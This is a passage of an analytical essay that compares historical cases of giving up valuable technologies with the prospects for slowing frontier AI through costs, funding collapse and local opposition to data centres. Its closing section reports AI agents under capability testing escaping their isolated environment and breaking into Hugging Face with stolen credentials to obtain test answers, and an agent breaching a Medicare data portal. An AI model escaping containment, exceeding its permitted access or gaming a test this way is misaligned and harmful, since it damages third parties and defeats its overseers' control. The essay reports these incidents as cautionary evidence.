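AI Impacts has studied three other cases in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up in each:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere | International bodies and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
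| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers, for COVID-19 vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but not for delay |

The first of these is a form of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate. Particles in the stratosphere would reflect some sunlight back into space, at a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that a large country acting alone might see a net gain of about $10 billion a year. Until 2006 the subject was taboo among climate scientists, who published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist,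 broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number had passed 50. Researchers have tried twice since 2010 to test the idea outdoors, and opponents stopped them both times. Governments will not use the technology without better evidence about its risks, which nobody can get without experiments.

The trillions in the table depend on the risks of releasing the particles being much smaller than those of unchecked warming. AI Impacts judges that they are, but it also attributes the inaction to nobody having done enough research to know that the risks are small. If the risks turn out to be large, governments have given up far less than the table suggests. Governments also lose little by waiting for now, because the particles would take effect within months or years and most of the benefit is decades away.

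Nuclear power is better evidence, because countries with the same technology made different choices. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that France gets 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011, although the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation there. Economists estimated that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year to running costs, and caused $1.8 billion in climate damage and about 1,100 early deaths from air pollution each year. They valued the avoided waste and accident risks at about $0.2 billion a year.

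The United States never banned nuclear power. Its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was being built, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Stricter noise limits had a similar effect on the 2707. AI Impacts could not determine whether opponents of nuclear power had meant to price it out of the market or the regulators had no reason to care about cost.

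AI Impacts puts the direct American loss at $16 billion a year. It assumes that nuclear power under better rules could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal and could supply a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. But nuclear power would save almost nothing if it replaced natural gas, and by 2022 coal supplied only a fifth of American electricity. The estimate therefore holds only if the new reactors would replace all the remaining coal. The health benefit depends less on which fuel is replaced. By the same study's figures, the switch would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year if it replaced coal and 2,000 if it replaced gas.

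In the third case, researchers could have tested COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, instead of waiting for some of them to catch the disease. These "challenge trials" might have brought the vaccines forward by a month or more. Nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. People will blame an ethics board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths among those still waiting for a vaccine. Some scientists doubted that the trials would have saved much time, because researchers first had to prepare a suitable strain of the virus. The estimate of lives lost depends heavily on how much time the trials would have saved.

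### Who would have gained?

Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. His main doubt about them is who could have captured the value. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might have earned little more by selling the same doses two months sooner. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot charge for. The people making the decisions may therefore have stood to gain something closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

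This doubt matters a great deal for AI, because Korzekwa expects companies to capture its value more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The three cases show that societies can go without large benefits spread thinly over everyone, but they are weaker evidence that a company will give up a large profit.

He finds more encouragement in the strength of social norms. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would have risked its existence as well as a fine. But norms against building nuclear plants without permission work partly because everyone can see a plant being built, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. The risks of nuclear power also grow roughly in proportion to the number of reactors, so Germany could reduce its own risk while France kept its reactors running. If a single AI system could endanger the whole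 world, restraint by only some countries would not be enough.

### Is restraint more common than it looks?

Three cases are too few to show how often people give up a valuable technology. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, offers a much longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some of his examples are long delays. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, and Japan's shoguns suppressed firearms for 250 years. Others are projects that governments considered and dropped, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, and an early Soviet version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States have considered or started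 between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Maas thinks even his list is too short. People remember the weapons states built and the treaties that failed to stop them, while the projects states dropped appear only in footnotes or leave no public record. Historians who come across such a project may assume it could never have worked. People who judge from memory will therefore underestimate how often states hold back.

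He is probably right about the direction of the error, but his argument does not show how large it is. Many forgotten projects must have been bad ideas, and finding more of those would not show that anyone had given up something valuable. Working out how often restraint succeeds would also require counting the tempting technologies that people built, which is just as difficult.

Several of the technologies Maas lists may have failed because they were not good enough. He attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Some readers of the essay found this implausible, since until recently batteries stored far too little energy to compete with petrol. Others replied that the two explanations overlap, because electric cars came to be seen as women's cars partly because they made shorter journeys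 and did not need cranking by hand. They added that greater demand would have paid for better batteries. That is possible, but better batteries took most of a century to develop, so the technical explanation seems stronger.

Maas accepts part of this objection. He says some projects ended because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political infighting. By his account, concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure was the real motive in only a few cases. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are probably his best evidence, because other countries had already shown that such weapons worked. But many of the states that abandoned these programmes could rely on a nuclear-armed ally or would have struggled to pay for a bomb.

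It is hard to sort abandoned technologies into those that were unworkable and those that were forbidden. The 2707, for example, was a bad investment partly because of noise rules. People who object to a technology can make it more expensive, and historians may later attribute its abandonment to cost alone.

Maas does not think his list gives much reason for optimism about AI. He names three features that helped people give up earlier technologies:

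- a long and uncertain path to the finished product, with nothing profitable to sell along the way;
- strong control of the technology by a single institution;
- public aversion to it.

Supersonic airliners had all three features to some degree, and these features overlap with the six conditions that made the aircraft easy to stop. Maas judged that AI had the three features weakly or not at all, because developers can sell useful systems long before they reach their final goal and no single institution is in charge. He was writing in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his judgement about public aversion is the most likely of the three to be out of date.

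### AI systems that developers have dropped

Organisations do drop AI systems. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson et al., 2024) examined 40 campaigns against particular systems. Most of the systems were already in use when their owners gave them up. The campaigns tended to have up to six stages. Critics discovered a problem, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner, who then decided whether to repair the system or drop it. In the last stage, the owner phased the system out while the people it had harmed sought redress. The campaign against the 2707 followed much the same course, except that it succeeded before anyone had built the aircraft.

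Johnson and colleagues chose cases in which the public objected, so their sample could not show how often developers stop for other reasons. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) tried to find out with two samples. For the first, they searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They looked for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal" in the field recording how the developer or user responded. They found 143 entries and removed 52 that either didn't involve an AI system or described one that nobody had really abandoned.

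That left 91 cases, or about 4% of the database. In 85% of them, the organisation had already put the system into use. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases, and the most common were discrimination and privacy. The 4% is a poor estimate of how often organisations give up harmful systems, because the search could find only the abandonments that contributors to the database had heard about and recorded.

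For the second sample, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who work on AI systems. They kept 28 responses, which described 12 projects that an organisation had abandoned and 5 that the respondent thought it should have abandoned but did not. Only one of the 12 had reached deployment. The table shows how many cases involved each kind of reason, and a case could involve several.

| Reason | Incident database (91), according to the text | Incident database (91), according to the summary table | Survey: abandoned (12) | Survey: continued despite doubts (5) |
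|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff or the public | 48 | 45 | 6 | 2 |
| Law and regulation | 38 | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Technical problems during development | 26 | 23 | 11 | 3 |
| Lack of money, skills, time or computing power | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Priorities and disagreements within the organisation | 3 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The paper's text and summary table give different figures for four of the six counts for the database. For technical problems, the text reports 26 cases, 23 of which concerned the model's performance, and the table may include only those 23. The four most common reasons are in the same order either way, but internal priorities are either the rarest reason or more than twice as common as a lack of resources, depending on which figures are used.

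The summary table also combines the five continued projects with the 12 abandoned ones, which makes a lack of resources look as important as internal priorities. Among the abandoned projects alone, technical problems came up in 11 of 12 and a lack of resources in half.

The two samples differ mainly because they cover projects at different stages. A system usually enters an incident database after it has harmed or alarmed someone. Reporters then describe the harm and the criticism but rarely see the budget. People inside an organisation see projects fail before outsiders hear of them, often because the data are poor or because buying an existing product would be cheaper. The survey is too small to give reliable percentages, and its respondents volunteered through professional networks. Although the survey was anonymous, they may also have been reluctant to report ethical problems with their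 own work.

The public explanation for abandoning a technology can leave out some of the reasons. Critics said that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, produced misinformation. According to Chappidi and Singh, a spokesperson mentioned the cost of maintaining the model when Stanford withdrew it. The cost and the critics' objections were both reasons to stop, as they were with the 2707.

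Many abandoned systems also come back. Chappidi and Singh excluded several such systems from their 91. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the rest. Many survey respondents also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects if they had more time or staff.

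### The companies that withdrew from facial recognition

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing faces in images with stored photographs. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, three large American companies limited their sales of it. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition, as Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. Amazon stopped police from using its Rekognition service for a year, but continued to supply groups that search for trafficking victims. Microsoft said it would not sell the software to police until a federal law governed its use, according to Dastin in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid stopped using the technology in its shops in July.

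These decisions are better examples of resisting temptation than Concorde's retirement is. The companies had a product that police forces were willing to buy, and its mistakes were most likely to harm members of the public. Researchers had found that Rekognition often misjudged the sex of people with darker skin, though Amazon disputed this. But the companies were under intense public pressure, so concern for their own reputations may explain much of what they did.

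IBM returned to the market three years later, in 2023, when it won a British Home Office contract to match faces and other biometric data for border control, passports, visas and police investigations. The contract was worth £54.7 million (a corrected figure), according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. Critics said searching for one face among many broke IBM's promise, which had also ruled out mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM insisted the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment", according to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM’s 70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023).

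The argument depends on what "general purpose" means. If it covers only standard products that anyone can buy, then a system made for one government is allowed, even though police work had worried people most in 2020. IBM had lost business by withdrawing, but the Home Office had not lost the capability, since part of the job was to take over a matching system that Fujitsu had already built.

Amazon extended its ban on police use indefinitely in May 2021, without explaining why. In January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was using Rekognition, according to Computer Weekly. Amazon may not have broken its promise, because Rekognition can also analyse images without comparing faces. But the case shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a promise that covers only one of a product's many uses.

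Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021. On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that the app for Meta's camera glasses contained code for a feature called NameTag, which appeared to identify people the wearer looked at. Meta had not switched it on and said it was only exploring the idea, but it had added the main components as early as January, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026).

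Meta removed the code a day after the report but denied that the timing was related, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attributes the removal to public anger. The timing makes that explanation more convincing than Meta's. But unlike an airline trying to revive Concorde, Meta could probably put NameTag back almost as quickly as it took it out.

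## Could dangerous AI capabilities become too expensive to pursue?

Amazon and IBM gave up facial recognition sales that would probably have made them money. Supersonic airliners, by contrast, lost money, which did more than any protest to keep their numbers small. If AI developers also lost money on more capable models, they might stop building them, including the more dangerous ones, without anyone forbidding it.

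### Raffel's argument

Raffel gives a reason to think dangerous AI capabilities could become too expensive to pursue. Developers improve language models largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power, and steady improvement takes exponentially growing investment. Raffel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training costs rise about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that suggest OpenAI's training costs have reached roughly $10 billion.

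Raffel also argues that existing models are good enough for much of what people ask of them. A model doesn't need to be able to solve open problems in mathematics to provide a taco recipe, for example. He describes a programmer who asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small fault in a user interface. Fable built an elaborate system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

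If Raffel is right on both points, the next improvement will eventually cost more than it is worth, as halving transatlantic flight time did. He raises this as a question and does not predict when it will happen. He suggests that developers might do better to shrink models that are already good enough than to build larger ones.

Fivefold annual growth in training costs cannot last long. Starting from $10 billion, costs would reach $50 billion after one year and $1.25 trillion after three. Unless revenue grows almost as fast, spending will have to slow down.

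### What Anthropic spends and earns

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its computing bill was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers as well as training, but they are consistent with the exponential growth Raffel describes.

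Revenue grew even faster. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports revenue of $16.95 billion for the quarter, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, while spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly five times as much. These figures imply that Anthropic's spending on computing fell from about $1.50 per dollar of revenue to about 60 cents, whereas Concorde's makers never earned more from the aircraft than they spent on it.

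Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which costs far more than long-term capacity. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss came from the rising value of debt that investors could convert into shares.

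The accounts also partly support Raffel. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts, which may have been a response to cheaper competitors, cost Anthropic about $600 million. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of this by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

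If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could not cover the later payments from its sales. The company warns investors in its prospectus that it cannot assure them revenue "will continue to grow at all". Its payment commitments also make it harder to change course, much as the treaty with France kept Britain paying for Concorde. But Anthropic has more freedom than Britain had, because it can use the same computers to serve customers instead of training larger models.

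### Could the money run out?

AI companies rely on investors and lenders to pay for computing power before customers do. At the end of October 2026, disappointing results from Intel and Amazon added to investors' worries about AI spending, and technology shares fell, according to Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Sell Off as Intel, Amazon Earnings Spook Investors* (2026). Large cloud companies also borrow heavily through bonds to build data centres. The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 that if AI share prices fell sharply, losses on such lending could threaten the financial system.

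Some companies that sell chips and computing power also invest in the developers who buy them. If a large developer stopped paying, its suppliers could lose both their sales and their investment.

Yet Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks that handled the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced a final total of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to $93.5 billion.

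In September the company already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. With the money from the share sale, it could cover the $69.8 billion due in the first year more than three times over, before other expenses. One successful sale is weak evidence of how investors would behave in a real crash, and weaker developers would probably find it much harder to raise money. But Anthropic's position is very different from Boeing's in 1971, when a single vote in Congress ended the 2707. Ending frontier AI development this way would require a great many investors to lose confidence at about the same time.

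### Are current models good enough?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures task difficulty. A model that can do a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

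METR put the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons more than twice as long or less than half as long.

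Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

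Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have relied too heavily on METR's results. An estimate extrapolated from METR's data gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, meaning they could complete tasks of that length 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

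Naam concludes that AI is improving more slowly than many people think, but the same evidence counts against the idea that models are already good enough. If an agent can be trusted with only 12 minutes of a researcher's work, employers would gain a lot from a better one. Epoch AI tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. According to Udinmwen, some researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, so at least a few users find imperfect agents valuable.

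The comparison with air travel is weakest here. Ordinary jets also got passengers to New York, so Concorde could save them only a few hours, while an AI agent that fails after completing most of a task may produce nothing useful. Raffel is probably right about taco recipes and small repairs, but the people who ask for those may not be the ones paying for frontier models. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from charges that heavy users pay for the amount of text and other data its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Concorde also had customers who would pay a lot for something better, but too few to support a large fleet, and AI developers could still find that they have the same problem.

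Even if customers stop paying for improvements, today's models may already be good enough for someone who wants to do harm. Raffel mentions an AI worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, whose makers reportedly combined a mediocre model with sophisticated supporting software. He uses it to show how much people can do with modest models, but it also shows that halting development at the present level would not remove every danger.

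### A known capability gets cheaper to run

Raffel's fivefold growth applies to building models more capable than any before them. Once a developer has reached a given capability, the cost of running it falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. On average, that cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

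Suppose a dangerous task, such as searching a large body of software for exploitable flaws, costs $1 million to run today. If its cost also fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $5,900 after two years and $455 after three. Almost anyone with a credit card could then pay for a task that only a government, a large company or a rich criminal group could afford at first.

Other ways of measuring the price give very different results:

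| What the estimate measures | Annual fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | $76,900 | $5,900 | $455 |
| The same, allowing for a slowdown | 75-fold at first, 4.7-fold two years later | $26,700 | $2,900 | $610 |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | about twofold | $482,000 | $232,000 | $112,000 |
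| Price per completed task (Zhu) | none | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The second row reflects Roodman and Bye's finding that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, perhaps because developers can briefly charge extra. The calculation assumes the decline slows steadily for two years, then continues at the slower rate. The slowdown hardly changes the result after three years.

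The last two rows come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which collected prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, process so much more text. Zhu's figures better reflect what the market as a whole charges. Roodman and Bye's method is closer to what someone would pay for one particular capability, since that buyer can choose the cheapest model that has it.

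Their figure could still be too high for real tasks, which are less tidy than test questions. One reader of the article objected that practical work also involves repeated attempts and people to check the results, and that these do not get cheaper at the same rate. The rate also varies by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. Even at the slower rate, a cost of $1 million would fall to about $30,000 in three years.

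Another reader asked how much of the fall in prices came from investors' subsidies, since AI companies have sold their services at a loss. If that money ran out, prices would have to rise. If developers had been charging half of what it cost to run their models, ending the subsidy would double the price. With prices falling 13-fold a year, that would undo little more than three months of decline.

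Supersonic flight never became cheaper in this way. Concorde needed about as much fuel per seat in 2003 as it had in 1976, and no cheaper aircraft could do the same thing. But an open-weight AI model on a home computer can often do what the best models did a year or less before, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Developers sometimes drop a product because it costs too much to run. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025, made short videos from written descriptions. A month later Bill Peebles, who led the project, called its economics "completely unsustainable". OpenAI closed it in March 2026, largely because it wanted the computing power for other products.

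Published figures for Sora's running costs range from about $1 million to $15 million a day. The higher figure comes from Forbes, which estimated in November 2025 that each video cost roughly $1.30 and guessed that users were making about 11 million a day. The lower one comes from the Wall Street Journal's reporting on Sora's closure, by which time many users had left. Both could be roughly right for their dates, but the $15 million was an outsider's estimate for a period of intense interest, not a confirmed cost.

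Even $1 million a day was too much if OpenAI could earn more by using the same chips for something else. Unlike an airline, which could do nothing with a Concorde except fly it, OpenAI could move its computers from making videos to writing software. The closure therefore freed resources for other AI capabilities.

Sora's closure did not end AI video either. Google and the Chinese companies ByteDance and Kuaishou continued to offer video generators, and Alibaba, also Chinese, had already released open-weight ones. Sora's users could switch to a competitor the same day, whereas Concorde's passengers had no other supersonic airline when British Airways and Air France retired the plane.

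### What a funding collapse would change

If investors stopped paying for larger models, new capabilities would arrive more slowly. Raffel cites another Epoch AI estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Combined with a fivefold rise in spending, this gives developers the equivalent of about 14 times as much computing power each year, ignoring changes in the price of chips. If spending stayed level, better methods alone would take about two and a half years to produce the same gain. If spending fell by 90%, they would take a little over two years to offset the cut.

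These delays could be underestimates, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a collapse in funding would leave less money for experiments. A deep and lasting collapse might hold back new dangerous capabilities for much longer. A few extra years would be valuable if governments and companies used them to repair vulnerable software or learn to control the models better.

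Existing capabilities would mostly survive if their developers went bankrupt. A bankrupt developer's creditors would own its model weights and data centres, and would have good reason to sell or use them. Their revenue would have to cover only electricity, staff and upkeep, not what the developer had spent on training. British Airways similarly made money from Concorde after the government had written off the price of the aircraft. Cheap second-hand chips could make known capabilities less expensive to run. Creditors would also have no control over open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

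Some funders might also stay after private investors left. An intelligence agency that wants to break into foreign computers does not need that capability to be profitable, and Britain and France kept paying for Concorde long after officials had told them it would not make a profit.

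## Could AI provoke the kind of opposition that the sonic boom did?

Governments may keep paying for a dangerous AI capability that makes no money, but elected ones must also consider voters. The sonic boom gave American voters a strong reason to object to supersonic airliners. Everyone under the flight path would hear it and know immediately what made it, and most of them would never fly in the aircraft. Few harms from AI have all of these properties. The closest match is the harm from data centres, which are buildings full of computers that can train and run AI models.

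### The campaign against data centres

People who live near a large data centre can see and hear it, and they worry that it will use up their water. People farther away may pay for the new power lines through their electricity bills. According to Fortune (2026), one resident asked, "who does that cost go to? It doesn't go to the developer."

In 2024 few Americans had heard of data centres. By August 2026 data centres were a major issue in the midterm elections, according to *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026). Developers looking for cheap land had moved into rural areas, where conservative ranchers and farmers joined left-leaning environmental groups in opposing them. In drought-stricken New Mexico, for example, Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter. An environmental group has challenged the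 project's permits to drill wells, and a Republican candidate for the county commission said that ranchers feared for their water rights.

The fullest count of disrupted projects comes from *Q1 2026* and other reports by Data Center Watch, which belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. The table also draws on Fortune, TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

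| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | not given | $98 billion | not given |
| All of 2025 | not given | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

Assuming no project was counted twice, opponents disrupted $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The number of opposition groups hardly grew in the second quarter, but some campaigns were very large. A petition against one project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures.

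Local governments have also passed moratoria, which are temporary bans on new data center construction. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports over 300 local bans and moratoria since 2023, the great majority of them from 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium in July, for up to a year.

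### Data centres in the November 2026 elections

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one. They won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 wanted tighter rules for data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoria, according to Data Center Watch.

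In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Opposition also came from Republicans. In Wisconsin, the winning Democrat, David Crowley, had opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him for being too soft on data centres.

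Voters also chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) takes these figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The result probably exaggerates national feeling, because local votes tend to happen where people already care about an issue. Some measures were also mild. The one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, only required voter approval for future tax incentives.

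It is unclear how many seats data centres decided. Clayton Tucker, the new Texas agriculture commissioner, thought his promise to fight them was critical to his victory. But ABC News reports that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, and candidates often mentioned them as one cause of high electricity prices. In 1971, members of Congress had to vote on the supersonic airliner by itself, whereas these voters chose between candidates who disagreed about many things.

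### Where the computing goes

Rerouting a supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles around one town would only have moved the boom to another, so people all along the route had good reason to support a national ban. A data centre affects one area, so its neighbours can solve their problem by getting the developer to build somewhere else. They can use AI just as easily when the computers are in another state.

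Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* puts the large cloud companies' capital spending at $785 billion and predicts that it will relocate rather than disappear. Iceotope has a commercial interest because it sells cooling equipment for data centres, but the prediction is plausible. Some places that banned data centres also had little to lose. *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (Izaguirre, 2026) points out that the state had almost no large ones when it acted. Boise, Idaho, passed a moratorium a week after the elections, when it had no applications to build a "mega data center".

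In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, checked project by project what the moratoria would delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, developers were planning about 21 gigawatts of data centres in places with moratoria, but the moratoria were likely to delay only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. Most of the others already had their permits, lay outside the area covered, or would not need approval until the moratorium had ended. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come into service in 2027, so the delayed capacity equals about three weeks of construction at that pace.

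This differs from Data Center Watch's $198 billion because the two groups counted different things. SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoria and left out a pause by Texas's environmental regulator. Data Center Watch includes projects that opponents disrupted by any means, and its totals do not distinguish short delays from cancellations. The SemiAnalysis figure is the better guide to what moratoria had done to computing capacity by October, but it predates the elections, and many of the new governors may pass stricter rules.

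Stricter rules could slow frontier AI if they made large sites scarce everywhere, and opposition is already spreading to Europe, Australia and South Africa. But a shortage of computing power would not necessarily affect the most dangerous capabilities first. A developer would probably cut its least profitable services, as OpenAI did with Sora, and keep its most capable models.

The moratoria also don't distinguish between safe and dangerous uses of computers. New York's applies to new projects that need 50 megawatts or more, whatever the computers are used for. Developers can also respond to the complaints without changing their models, by paying for their own power supply or recycling their cooling water. Two days after the elections, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds. According to Iceotope, councils still reject projects that include such concessions. But if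 the concessions eventually win people over, the opposition could fade while the models become more dangerous.

### Break-ins that nobody heard

AI agents have already caused harm that bears more directly on dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when the agents escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

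About 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the break-in was an attempt to get the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other data, models or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

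A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In Oklahoma City, people could feel their houses shake and call the FAA the same morning. Most people whose information is on a computer can't tell when an AI agent has broken into it. Even a government took about three months to learn of the Medicare breach. The public usually depends on the developer or the victim to reveal that an incident happened and that AI caused it.

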